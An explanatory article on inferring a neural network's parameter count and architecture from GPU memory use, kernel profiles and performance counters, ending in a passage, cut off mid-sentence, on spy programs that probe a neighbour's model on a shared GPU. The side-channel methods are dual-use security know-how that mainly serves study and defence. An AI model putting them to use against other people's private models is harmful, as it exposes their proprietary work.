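# Inferring model size and architecture from GPU memory use and kernel traces

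## What a GPU job is made of and what can be recorded about it

Architecture inference from GPU traces means working out a neural network's size and structure from measurements of the hardware that runs it, without access to its weights or code. The hardware is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel. A GPU that runs a network fills part of its memory, draws power, warms up and executes a long series of small programs, and all of these effects vary with the network. Security researchers call such an effect a side channel. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of the field, separates attacks that recover a model's architecture from attacks that recover its parameters or its users' inputs. Architecture here means the number, type and dimensions of the layers, which determine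 how many parameters a model has but not their values.

Much of the interest in inferring a model's size and architecture comes from cloud computing, where operators rent GPUs to customers who run private models. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) adds a regulatory reason, since proposals to limit or register large training runs depend on regulators being able to tell what the chips are doing.

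### A small transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden size. The vectors pass through L layers of identical shape. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. Both steps mostly multiply the vectors by matrices of learned numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters, which then stay fixed during inference, the ordinary use of a finished model.

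In a toy model with h = 8 and two layers, attention uses three 8 × 8 matrices to turn each vector into a query, a key and a value, and a fourth to combine the results. These four matrices hold 256 parameters. The feed-forward step widens each vector from 8 numbers to 32 and narrows it back to 8, using two matrices of 256 parameters each. One layer holds 768 parameters, or 12 × 8², and the toy model holds 1,536.

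*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) derives the general rule that a transformer with L layers and hidden size h has about 12 × L × h² parameters. Each layer has 3h² in the query, key and value matrices, h² in the output matrix and 8h² in the feed-forward step. If L = 32 and h = 4,096, each layer has about 201 million parameters and all 32 layers have about 6.4 billion.

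The rule gives only a rough estimate of size from depth and width. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (Anthony, Hatef and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller count of 12h²L + 13hL + (v + s)h, where v is the vocabulary size in tokens and s is the length of the input sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and sequences of 2,048, the extra terms add about 215 million parameters to the example, a little over 3%. A larger error can come from the feed-forward step, because many newer models use three matrices there instead of two. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) counts such layers as 4h² plus three times h times the inner width. If the inner width is 4h, the example grows to 8.6 billion parameters; if it is 8h/3, the count returns to 6.4 billion. According to *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a widely used open model,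 has the same 32 layers and width of 4,096 as the example, but it has about 8 billion parameters, as its name indicates.

Batch size is the number of sequences that the program processes together. It stacks them into one tall matrix, with a row for every token, and multiplies the whole stack by each parameter matrix in turn. Anthony and colleagues write out the multiplications in one layer of the standard design. For h = 4,096, a single sequence of 2,048 tokens and 32 attention heads (parallel slices of the vector, each 128 numbers wide), they are:

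| Step | Multiplication | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | (2,048 × 4,096) by (4,096 × 12,288) | 50.3 million |
| Attention scores | 32 of (2,048 × 128) by (128 × 2,048) | none |
| Scores applied to values | 32 of (2,048 × 2,048) by (2,048 × 128) | none |
| Output of attention | (2,048 × 4,096) by (4,096 × 4,096) | 16.8 million |
| Feed-forward, widening | (2,048 × 4,096) by (4,096 × 16,384) | 67.1 million |
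| Feed-forward, narrowing | (2,048 × 16,384) by (16,384 × 4,096) | 67.1 million |

With a batch of four, the tall matrices have 8,192 rows instead of 2,048 and the 32 small attention products become 128, while the parameters stay the same.

### From a layer to a kernel

To create the widening step, a programmer writes one line requesting a linear layer in a framework such as PyTorch. PyTorch turns that line into an operation named addmm, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, and passes it to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library. The library selects a kernel, a small program for the GPU, and the host processor puts it in a queue. The kernel starts slightly later; in one example trace from NVIDIA, it started about 20 microseconds after the launch call began. *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes the same path for image models, whose convolutions (small filters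 that slide across a picture) go to a different NVIDIA library, cuDNN.

cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same mathematics. They differ partly in how they cut up the result. A kernel divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads, a thread block, which runs on one of the GPU's processors. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* lists common tiles from 64 × 64 up to 256 × 128. Large tiles reuse data better, while small ones yield more pieces to spread over the chip, so the best choice depends on the size of the matrices. cuBLAS makes the choice at run time with a recommender that NVIDIA trained on measured timings for many shapes and number formats. In the example in NVIDIA's *Introducing Grouped GEMM APIs in cuBLAS and More Performance Updates*, its picks reach 93% of the best available speed on average.

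The dimensions also set the number of thread blocks. *Xtrace* (2026), which presents a tool for timing the inside of kernels, includes a matrix multiplication with a 2,048 × 2,048 output on NVIDIA's B300. cuBLAS selected a kernel with 128 × 256 tiles, so the launch has 16 × 8 = 128 thread blocks.

Run time rises in steps as the number of tiles grows. An A100, an older data-center GPU, has 108 processors, each of which can work on one 256 × 128 tile at a time. NVIDIA's guide gives the example of an output with 2,304 rows and 1,536 columns, which makes 9 × 12 = 108 tiles, or one round of work. Widening the output to 1,544 columns adds a thirteenth column of tiles, for a total of 117. The extra nine tiles need a second round, so run time roughly doubles for half a percent more columns. NVIDIA forced the tile size for this test. When cuBLAS is free to choose, it may switch to another tile size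 and make the jump smaller.

The choice of kernel also depends on the divisibility of the matrix dimensions. Xin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Smaller Is Slower?*, profiled matrix multiplications on an A100 and found that cuBLAS used its own optimized kernel when the dimension they tested was a multiple of 8, a second kernel for other even numbers and a third for odd ones. In attention, PyTorch used the fast FlashAttention kernel only when the width of a head was a multiple of 8, and increasing the width from 128 to 129 raised the run time by about 90%. Run time also rose by about 30% between 1,728 and 1,729 rows, where the library's heuristic chose an inefficient kernel. A kernel's name and duration therefore give coarse, irregular information about the shape of the matrices.

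### Three grades of record

Device counters are readings for the GPU as a whole. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them, read once a second through NVML, NVIDIA's management library. With made-up values, one line might read: 14:03:07, GPU utilization 97%, memory utilization 58%, memory used 61,340 MB, power 612 W, temperature 66 °C, processor clock 1,755 MHz, memory clock 2,619 MHz, 12 MB/s sent to the host and 35 MB/s received. NVIDIA's command-line tool nvidia-smi reports such readings once by default. It can also loop, repeating the query every five seconds unless the user sets another interval, which can be given in milliseconds.

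Lines of this kind don't list kernels. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines utilization as the share of the last sample period, between a sixth of a second and a second, during which at least one kernel was running. Because this doesn't measure how much of the chip was in use, a tiny kernel that ran without pause on a small part of it would register as 100% utilization.

Kernel summaries and kernel traces come from a profiler, a tool that logs each launch. Hugging Face's *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 1)* explains that a summary gives statistics for each operation, while a trace shows when each operation ran. A trace has one line per launch, with the kernel's name, start time and duration. A summary has one line per kernel for the entire run. Anwar and colleagues include a summary of ten inferences of RoBERTa, a language model, on NVIDIA's T4. In it, the kernel volta_sgemm_128x64_tn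 took 29.67% of the time, or 169.89 milliseconds over 720 calls, with an average of 235.96 microseconds. The kernel's name indicates matrix multiplication in 32-bit precision ("sgemm") and the tile size (128x64), but its line in the summary doesn't include the dimensions of the matrices.

Even so, the number of calls gives a clue to the number of layers. The kernel's 720 calls over ten inferences come to 72 per inference, and a related kernel with 128 × 128 tiles ran 24 times per inference. Because a transformer repeats one layer, these counts would fit 24 layers that each call the first kernel three times and the second once. They would also fit 12 layers, with six calls to the first and two to the second in each. The same run made 3,250 launch calls in total, so a full trace would have thousands of lines, while the summary has about 15 for kernels. A trace also preserves the order in which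 layers run, but Anwar and colleagues chose summaries, arguing that averages smooth out scheduling noise that disturbs a trace.

Performance counters record what happened inside a single kernel, such as instructions executed, bytes moved and cache hits. Each line gives a kernel launch, a counter name and a value. The NVIDIA forum thread *How to measure the number of HBM bytes read/written for a kernel?* recommends the counter dram__bytes_read.sum, which gives the total number of bytes the kernel read from the GPU's main memory. For the query, key and value step in the table above, at two bytes per number, the parameter matrix is 101 MB and the input is 17 MB. If the kernel read each number from memory exactly once, the counter would show about 117 MB. Repeated reads would raise that figure and data already in the cache would lower it, but it reflects the layer's dimensions much more directly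 than a temperature or a utilization percentage does.

Collecting that detail takes time because the hardware can collect only a few counters at once. Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's kernel profiler, therefore runs the same kernel repeatedly and restores the memory between runs, as NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains. Most of the added time comes from this repetition and from counters that require the profiler to patch the kernel's instructions; reading the hardware counters adds very little. The profiler can record the shape of the launch, including the number of thread blocks, without repeating the kernel. Rahman and Tajdari report an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for Wave, a monitoring system built on performance counters, and no measurable slowdown for device counters. Permissions on the machine determine who may read each record.

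### Running the inference backwards

An observer who has only kernel timings or a memory reading has to work backward to the model's dimensions. This is an inverse problem, and it may have more than one solution. An engineer who has the model can work forward from dimensions to kernels to timings, either by calculation or by running the model.

Different configurations can give the same values, as several of the examples above show. An output of 1,024 × 4,096 makes 128 tiles of 128 × 256, as does the 2,048 × 2,048 output in *Xtrace*. In NVIDIA's A100 test, every width from 1,544 to 1,664 columns makes 117 tiles and so takes about the same time. Four sequences of 2,048 tokens and eight of 1,024 produce identical multiplications wherever parameters are involved, and only the attention products differ. The number of attention heads does not affect the parameter count. Anthony and colleagues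 compare two versions of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, one with 64 heads and one with 40, which have the same width but run at different speeds.

Run time is an even weaker guide to model size when batches are small. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) reports tests on synthetic 12-layer models of different widths. At a batch size of 1,024, the model of width 128 ran almost nine times as fast as the one of width 1,024, but the gap was only 8% at a batch size of 4. By the 12Lh² rule, the wider model has 64 times as many parameters in its layers, so an observer who timed only small batches could miss that difference.

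Model designers narrow the possibilities further by avoiding dimensions that run slowly. An A100 works best with widths that are multiples of 64, and of the sixteen multiples of 8 from 1,544 to 1,664, only 1,600 and 1,664 are also multiples of 64. Designers also copy one another. Anthony and colleagues note that OPT, GPT-Neo, Cerebras-GPT, RedPajama-INCITE and Pythia all use the shape of GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version. An observer who recovers most of that shape can guess the rest with some confidence, but cannot tell from the shape which of those models is running.

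### Three questions

Studies of GPU traces ask different things of them, and their success rates are easy to confuse.

Some researchers try to identify which known model is running. Anwar and colleagues collected kernel summaries from 90 architectures and trained classifiers to match a new summary to one of them. Such a classifier always returns one of its candidates, even when the true model is not among them.

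Other methods try to infer the dimensions of a model that nobody has catalogued. The code repository for sept-usc's *Wave* does this to check a customer's declaration about model size. It searches for dimensions that fit the performance counters but violate the declared limit. If it finds none, the declaration passes the check. The search does not have to identify a single model, which is sensible because the problem has many solutions.

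Other studies identify only what kind of job is running. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separates training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using device counters alone. Accuracy on this task is a poor guide to accuracy on Anwar and colleagues' task, because random guessing would be right about half the time with two equally common answers but only about once in 90 with their list. For dimensions, the percentage of exactly right answers is often the wrong measure, since an estimate of 6 billion parameters for a 6.4-billion-parameter model is a good one.

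One answer can help an observer find another. If an observer matches a job to a published model, the model's documentation gives its dimensions. Knowing whether a job is training or inference helps the observer estimate model size from memory use. Training stores extra numbers for every parameter that inference does not need, so models of very different sizes can use the same amount of memory.

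## Working back from memory use to parameter count

Memory use is the most direct way to estimate a model's size, because each parameter takes up a known number of bytes. A model with P parameters needs 2P bytes to store them at 16 bits each, and P/2 bytes at 4 bits. An observer can therefore estimate the parameter count by dividing the memory in use by the bytes per parameter. The result is usually too high because the memory also holds other data, the amount of which depends on the job, the software and its settings.

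### What fills the memory

*Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides training memory into weights, gradients, optimizer state, activations and a remainder such as the GPU's own system memory. Weights are the stored parameters. Each parameter has a gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error. The optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also stores two running averages per parameter as optimizer state, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Activations are the intermediate results of a pass through the layers. In training, they stay in memory until a second, backward pass has used them to compute the gradients, but in inference the program can discard them layer by layer.

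A language model that generates text also keeps a KV cache, which stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Jobs that span several GPUs need buffers for data in transit. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) puts these buffers at 0.8 to 2 GB per GPU and estimates that fragmentation, meaning unusable gaps between blocks of memory, takes another 5 to 30% of the total in training.

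| Contents | Size | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits, 0.5 at 4 bits | All jobs |
| Gradients | 2 or 4 bytes per parameter | Training |
| Adam's optimizer state | 8 to 12 bytes per parameter | Training |
| Activations | Grow with batch size and sequence length | Mostly training |
| KV cache | 2 × layers × width of the keys × bytes per number, for each token | Text generation |
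| Communication buffers | 0.8 to 2 GB per GPU | Jobs on several GPUs |
| Fragmentation | 5 to 30% of the total | Mostly training |

The common estimate for training is 16 bytes per parameter. It assumes mixed precision, in which the GPU does most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers while the optimizer updates a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. The 16-bit weights and gradients take 2 bytes each, and the 32-bit copy and Adam's two averages take 4 bytes each. Training entirely in 32 bits also takes 16 bytes, with 4 for the weight, 4 for the gradient and 8 for the averages.

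Customers can use more or less memory than this figure. Zhang and Su assume 32-bit gradients but keep Adam's averages in 16 bits, for a total of 14 bytes per parameter. Glentis and colleagues list more than thirty methods that reduce some part of the total. One of them, GaLore, compresses each gradient matrix before Adam computes its averages. Compressing a matrix from 4,096 rows to 512 shrinks the averages to an eighth of their size. BAdam updates one block of the model at a time, so it needs optimizer state only for that block.

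The largest departure comes from LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a thickness of 16, the thin matrices have 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many as the original. Even at 16 bytes per parameter, they add only about an eighth of a byte per original parameter. Apart from activations, such a job uses about 2.1 bytes per parameter, so its memory use resembles that of inference.

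### A reading of 560 GB

Suppose that eight 80 GB GPUs hold a single copy of one model and have 560 GB of memory in use. If the job is ordinary mixed-precision training, the model has at most about 35 billion parameters (560 GB ÷ 16 bytes per parameter). The limit is 280 billion for 16-bit inference and 1,120 billion for 4-bit inference, which is 32 times the training limit. Classifiers that separate training from inference can narrow this range, but they don't identify the number format, and dividing by 16 would give too low a limit for a LoRA job.

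Each limit assumes that memory holds only per-parameter data. Zhang and Su's allowances for buffers and fragmentation would leave between 376 and 526 GB of the 560 GB for everything else. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for 23.5 to 33 billion parameters, and activations would lower the figure further. The correction can be far larger for inference. The 32-layer model from the earlier example has 6.4 billion parameters, which take up only 13 GB at 16 bits. Its KV cache needs about 0.52 MB per token in the standard design, so a million cached tokens would fill most of the remaining memory. A 16-bit model using 560 GB could therefore have 6.4 billion parameters or forty times as many.

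Even an exact parameter count would not determine the model's depth and width. By the 12Lh² rule, 32 layers of hidden size 4,096 have 6.44 billion parameters, and so do 64 layers of hidden size 2,896, because doubling the depth and dividing the width by the square root of two leaves Lh² unchanged. A designer would be more likely to choose 2,880, which, unlike 2,896, is a multiple of 64, and which gives 6.37 billion parameters. No memory reading is accurate enough to detect that 1% difference.

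The two shapes do differ in how much memory they need for the KV cache and most activations. Both grow with the product of depth and width, which is 41% larger for the deeper model. An observer who knew how many tokens were in memory could use this difference to tell the shapes apart. Without that number, the deeper model looks the same as the shallower one holding 41% more tokens.

In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, memory use indicates the total number of parameters, not the number used for a given token. The open model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Each of its mixture layers has one expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which the model chooses eight per token. Zhang and Su calculate that the weights take 1,250 GB at 16 bits, so the eight GPUs in the example could not hold them. At 4 bits, the weights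 would take about 336 GB, leaving 224 GB for the KV cache and overheads.

### Activations, the KV cache and batch size

Activation memory is the part of the footprint from which an observer might infer batch size. Zhang and Su derive its size for DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the intermediate results that each step must keep. Their example spreads the model over 16 groups of GPUs, most of which have four layers, and splits much of the attention work in each group between two GPUs. With b sequences of s tokens and DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, their formula for one GPU comes to about

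activation memory in bytes = b × (780,000 × s + 1,280 × s²).

The first term covers the vectors that each layer keeps for every token. The second covers attention scores, which link every token to every other token. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the terms come to 3.2 GB and 21.5 GB, or 24.7 GB in total. Two sequences need 49 GB, and four need 99 GB, which is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold.

An observer who knows the model and the sequence length can calculate batch size by subtracting the fixed part from the memory reading and dividing by the memory per sequence. If the attention kernel stores the full table of scores, the squared term also helps distinguish batches with the same number of tokens. Two sequences of 2,048 tokens then need 13.9 GB, while one of 4,096 needs 24.7 GB. FlashAttention and similar kernels never store the full table, so both batches need 3.2 GB and only the total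 number of tokens affects the reading.

Recomputation removes most of the remaining activation memory. The program stores only the input of each block of layers and repeats the forward calculation to recover the rest during the backward pass. In Zhang and Su's example, full recomputation reduces activation memory for one 4,096-token sequence from 24.7 GB to 0.24 GB. Their estimate for communication buffers spans a range of 1.2 GB, equal to the activation memory of five such sequences, so total memory use would not give a reliable batch size. But recomputation makes the parameter count easier to estimate, because it leaves less unrelated data in memory.

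Activation memory also may not reveal the full batch size, because training programs often split a batch into micro-batches, process them in turn and update the parameters once at the end. The b in the formula is the size of a micro-batch, so a job that processes 64 micro-batches per update can have the same footprint as one that processes eight.

During text generation, the KV cache replaces stored activations. For the 32-layer example at 16 bits, each token needs 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 524 KB, where the first 2 stands for keys and values. A conversation of 2,048 tokens takes 1.1 GB. Newer models shrink the cache by sharing keys and values among attention heads. If four heads share each set, the example needs only 131 KB per token. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of each layer into 512 numbers and adds 64 for the token's position. With 61 layers, it needs 70 KB per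 token, less than a seventh of the 524 KB for the 6.4-billion-parameter example. Cache size per token is therefore a poor guide to parameter count, even when an observer can measure it.

### Memory held in reserve

The driver reports how much GPU memory a program has reserved, which can be much more than the program is using. PyTorch obtains memory in large blocks called segments and divides them among its tensors, the arrays that hold weights, activations and other data. When the program frees a tensor, PyTorch keeps the space for later use. According to PyTorch's documentation, nvidia-smi still counts this unused space as used. It shows as free only after PyTorch releases it, for instance when the program calls *torch.cuda.memory.empty_cache*.

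In an example from the forum thread *Understanding the difference between the caching behavior of cuda caching allocator*, PyTorch still held more than 60 GiB after the program freed its data. It released that memory only when the program requested 70 GiB and the GPU could not supply it. A memory reading from a PyTorch job is therefore closer to the highest use so far than to current use, and one unusually large batch can raise it for the rest of the run.

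Block sizes add a smaller error. *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator* (zdevito, 2022) explains that when PyTorch needs a new block, or segment, it takes 2 MB for a request under 1 MB and 20 MB for one under 10 MB. It rounds larger requests up to a multiple of 2 MB. Later tensors can use the spare space if they fit, which depends on the order of events. In an example from *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025), the same tensors needed either 196 MB or 118 MB of segments, depending on when the program freed one of them. Small changes in batch size can also leave unusable slivers in each layer's segments, and PyTorch's documentation notes that this can happen more than 50 times in a model with more than 50 layers.

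Serving software can completely hide a model's size. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives its KV cache whatever memory remains within a set limit. For years the default limit was 90% of the GPU's memory, according to an older version of vLLM's documentation. In November 2026, the documentation gave a default of 100% on NVIDIA GPUs when vLLM can size the cache from measured free memory, as it normally does, and 92% otherwise. Under the normal setting, an 80 GB GPU appears almost full with any model that fits on it.

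In the GitHub discussion *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, a user who had loaded Vicuna-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was surprised to see about 23 GB in use. The weights need only 14 GB at 16 bits, and the rest was reserved cache. An observer who divided 23 GB by 2 bytes per parameter would have guessed 11.5 billion parameters. The 560 GB in the example could arise in a similar way, because under vLLM's old default, eight 80 GB GPUs would show about 576 GB in use whether the model was small or large.

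JAX, Google's framework for training and running models, reserves 75% of a GPU's memory when it performs its first operation, according to JAX's *GPU memory allocation*. TensorFlow, an older Google framework, also reserves memory in advance by default. An 80 GB GPU running JAX would show about 60 GB in use before the program loads any weights. Customers can change how much memory either framework reserves or turn off the reservation, so a reading of exactly 75% suggests JAX but doesn't prove it.

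### Copies, shards and data kept elsewhere

For a job on many GPUs, an observer must also decide how to add the readings together. In data-parallel training, groups of GPUs hold copies of the same parameters and process different data. Sharding reduces this duplication by splitting some or all of the data among the groups. Zhang and Su calculate the effect for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs, using ZeRO, a sharding method from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. They chose the settings for illustration and do not claim that DeepSeek used them. Each GPU starts with 6.25 billion parameters and the corresponding training data:

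| What the GPUs split among themselves | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer state | Total per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 11.64 GB | 23.3 GB | 46.6 GB | 81.54 GB |
| Optimizer state | 11.64 GB | 23.3 GB | 5.52 GB | 40.46 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 11.64 GB | 2.76 GB | 5.52 GB | 19.92 GB |
| All three | 1.38 GB | 2.76 GB | 5.52 GB | 9.66 GB |

These totals exclude activations, buffers and fragmentation, yet they differ by more than a factor of eight for the same model on the same machines.

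Adding up the memory of all the GPUs gives a good estimate only when the job shards everything. Fourteen of the sixteen groups of layers are identical and contain about 644 billion of the model's parameters. Without further sharding, the 896 GPUs that run them hold 5.6 trillion parameters, most of them copies. With full sharding they hold 664 billion, and dividing their combined memory by 14 bytes per parameter gives a count within about 3% of the true one. In the 560 GB example, if each of the eight GPUs held a complete copy of the model's training state, the model could have at most 4.4 billion parameters instead of 35 billion.

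Unlike copies, offloading makes a model look smaller than it is. Offloading moves data to the host computer's memory until the GPU needs it. Shi and Elkhatib (2025), in *Accurate GPU Memory Prediction for Deep Learning Jobs through Dynamic Analysis*, describe AntMan, a system that offloads data when a GPU runs short of memory, and note that this slows training. If a customer kept all gradients and optimizer state on the host, only 2 bytes per parameter would remain on the GPUs. The limit in the 560 GB example would then rise from 35 billion to 280 billion parameters for training as well.

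The phrase "at most" therefore holds only for a job that doesn't use offloading and needs at least the assumed number of bytes per parameter. Offloading on that scale should be noticeable in device counters, which include the rate of traffic between GPU and host. For a model with 100 billion parameters, sending the 16-bit gradients to the host once per update moves 200 GB each time.

### The rise while weights load

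A log of memory use over time can reveal more than the final level. A program must copy a model's weights to the GPU before serving it, which raises memory use by the size of the weights. In its normal mode, vLLM at first reserves only a range of addresses for the KV cache, then claims the physical memory after a warm-up, once it can measure how much is free. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits should therefore produce a climb to a little over 16 GB, a short pause and a jump to nearly the full capacity of the GPU. The final level would be the same for any model that fits, but the level during the pause depends mostly on the weights.

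Training in PyTorch also begins with loading the weights. Shi and colleagues describe gradients appearing in the first backward pass, Adam creating its averages at the first update, and memory use settling by the second or third round. In 32-bit training, a model with 1 billion parameters would take 4 GB for the weights, another 4 GB for gradients and 8 GB for Adam's averages. The later steps are harder to see from outside. By the time Adam creates its averages, the program has finished with the activations, and PyTorch may put the averages in memory it kept from them, so the driver's reading might barely change.

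The loading step is also an imperfect guide to parameter count. A rise of 16 GB could mean 8 billion parameters at 16 bits or 32 billion at 4 bits. A program with several copies of a model loads the weights several times. The observer must also have been recording when the job started, which is easier for a cloud operator with continuous logs than for an attacker who arrives later. JAX's default settings hide the loading step, because the weights go into memory that JAX has already reserved.

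For vLLM inference and much PyTorch training, the rise should still be a better guide to model size than the plateau. This follows from how the programs allocate memory, not from an experiment. Shi and colleagues studied the sequence to predict peak memory and did not try to recover parameter counts from it.

### How well memory use follows from the code

Engineers build tools that predict a job's memory use from the customer's code, because a job that runs out of memory fails. Shi and colleagues cite reports that 9% of failed training jobs at Microsoft and Meta failed this way. The accuracy of these tools gives a rough limit on how well an outsider can work back from memory use to parameter count, because an outsider who lacks the code is unlikely to do better.

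Shi and Elkhatib's tool, VeritasEst, predicts peak GPU memory use without needing a GPU. It runs a few rounds of training on a CPU and logs every allocation and release of memory. From this log, it reconstructs each block's size and lifetime and links the block to a layer. It then corrects for known differences between CPUs and GPUs. For example, gradients disappear quickly on a CPU but remain on a GPU until the program clears them. Finally, it replays the corrected sequence through a simulation of PyTorch's memory allocator and takes the highest total as its prediction.

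Shi and Elkhatib tested VeritasEst on 16 image-recognition networks with five optimizers and a range of batch sizes. The median error was 5.46%. In 13.59% of cases, either the prediction was wrong about whether the job would fit on the GPU, or the job ran out of memory when limited to the predicted amount. With the simplest optimizer, errors for individual runs ranged from 0.17% to 32.56%.

xMem, by Shi and colleagues, extends this method to transformers. They evaluated it in 5,209 runs and compared its predictions with the highest NVML reading, sampled every millisecond. An operator sees the same quantity, though usually less often. The median error was about 3% for image networks and 4% for transformers. On three larger language models, the errors were 1.0% for one with 1.5 billion parameters, 9.0% for one with 3 billion and 4.3% for one with 4 billion. All tests used a single GPU, so they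 don't cover the sharding and communication that large training jobs involve.

An error of 4% on a 70 GB reading is 2.8 GB, which corresponds to 175 million parameters at 16 bytes each or 1.4 billion at 2 bytes each. This uncertainty would be small for most purposes, but the 4% figure applies only to someone who has the program and can run it.

The results for an older method, DNNMem, indicate how much that access contributes. DNNMem works from a description of the network's operations and does not run the training code. Its errors on the same three language models were 37%, 52.3% and 44.6%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DNNMem, because its code is not public and Shi and colleagues had to rebuild it from the published description. But DNNMem did have the full architecture, which an outside observer would have to infer.

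Part of the difference comes from details unrelated to the architecture. Shi and colleagues moved the call that clears the gradients from just before the backward pass to the start of each training iteration. The tensors took up similar amounts of memory in both versions, but the memory that PyTorch held differed substantially. An outsider can't infer this choice from the parameter count, and ignoring it could make an estimate based on the memory reading wrong.

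### An early attempt with vision networks

In *DeepPeep*, Jha, Mittal and colleagues (2020) used memory footprints to help identify compact vision networks, which are image-recognition models designed to run on modest hardware. They assumed that the attacker was either the cloud provider or another customer, and could also measure running time, power and the share of time taken by certain kernels. They examined 15 networks in six families and wrote rules by hand to identify first the family and then the network within it.

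Memory use was most helpful for distinguishing similar architectures. SqueezeNet 1.0 and 1.1 have almost the same number of parameters, but with one image at a time they used 615 MB and 587 MB on an NVIDIA P100, and the gap widened with larger batches. DenseNet could also be distinguished from SqueezeNext by how its memory use grew with batch size. Jha and colleagues call DenseNet's growth exponential, but it was more likely linear with a steeper slope, since activation memory normally rises in proportion to batch size. Their rules could not distinguish Inception-V2 from a variant called SE-BN-Inception.

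The measurements also show that memory use can be a poor guide to parameter count. One version of SqueezeNext, with 0.54 million parameters, used 1,019 MB, while AlexNet, an older network with 61 million, used 1,015 MB. SqueezeNext's weights take only about 2 MB at 32 bits, so most of its memory went to activations and fixed overheads.

Batch size had a much clearer effect. MobileNet-V1 used 733 MB with one image and 7,206 MB with 56, or about 118 MB for each additional image. An attacker who already knew the network could have used that slope to estimate the batch size. An attacker who knew neither the network nor the batch size would have had to compare readings at several batch sizes, as Jha and colleagues did. Someone who only watches a customer's job cannot do this, because the customer sets the batch size. Jha and colleagues give no success rate for networks other than the 15 they used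 to make the rules.

One tested defense changes how MobileNet-V1 groups its filters. The strongest version raised the number of parameters by 33% and cut the time for a forward pass from 1,286 to 174 milliseconds. Memory use went from 7,206 to 7,204 MB.

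## Attacks by a neighbour on a shared GPU

When two users run programs on the same GPU, each program affects how fast the other runs. Security researchers have used this effect to study a neighbour's neural network. The attacker runs a small program, the spy, alongside the victim's job. The spy cannot read the victim's memory or list its kernels, but the spy's performance changes with what the victim is doing. The attacker records these changes while networks of known design are running, then trains a classifier to recognize the same patterns when the victim runs an unknown one.

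Programs can share an NVIDIA GPU in two main ways. By default, they take turns, and each program has the whole GPU to itself during its turn, or time slice. Between turns, the GPU saves one program's state and loads the next program's, which is called a context switch. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The other way is Multi-Process Service (MPS), an optional feature that lets kernels from several programs run at the same time. Programs under MPS compete for caches and memory all the time, while programs that take turns mostly affect each other by making each other wait and by pushing each other's data out of the caches.

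### Competition for caches and memory

In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) described what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks between two programs on a GPU. One of their signals was the amount of free GPU memory, which any CUDA program can read by calling cudaMemGetInfo. Their spy program could do this every 60 microseconds, and each change showed when another program had claimed or released memory, and how much. They used this signal to identify, with about 90% accuracy, which of 200 popular sites a user had opened in a web browser.

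Naghibijouybari and colleagues did not try the memory signal on neural networks, but it should work there too. A spy that subtracts its own memory use from the total in use gets roughly the victim's memory footprint, though it is still difficult to work back from that to a parameter count. As a defense, they suggested rounding the memory figures the GPU reports. Rounding to 8 MB cut the precision of website identification to about 7%, but it would hardly protect a large model, whose weights take up many gigabytes.

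One attack on a neural network used performance counters. The spy could read counters only for its own kernels, but the victim's activity changed the values. For example, if the victim's data pushed the spy's data out of a shared cache, the spy's next access to that data went to main memory, and its count of cache misses rose.

The victim, a small training program from the Rodinia GPU benchmark collection, ran beside the spy under MPS. Naghibijouybari and colleagues varied the number of neurons in the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 and recorded ten runs at each size. A larger input layer has more weights, so the victim moves more data and competes with the spy for longer.

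The spy launched several hundred short kernels in a row, enough to span one full kernel of the victim's. Some of its threads read from the caches and main memory while others kept the arithmetic units busy, so that the victim would disturb at least some of them. The spy read its counters after every kernel. For each counter, the attacker reduced the series of readings to a few statistics, such as the minimum, average, slope and skew. According to the later journal version, *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019), the classifier used the 20 most informative of these statistics, mainly from counters of main-memory reads and writes, cache misses and stalled instructions.

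The best classifier compared each new run with the three most similar recorded runs. On a GeForce GTX 745, a desktop graphics card, it had a precision of 88.6% and a recall of 86.3%. Precision is the share of a classifier's answers of one kind that are correct: of all the runs that it labels "1,024 neurons", how many really had 1,024. Recall is the share of the true cases that it finds: of all the runs with 1,024 neurons, how many it labels that way. The F1 score combines the two:

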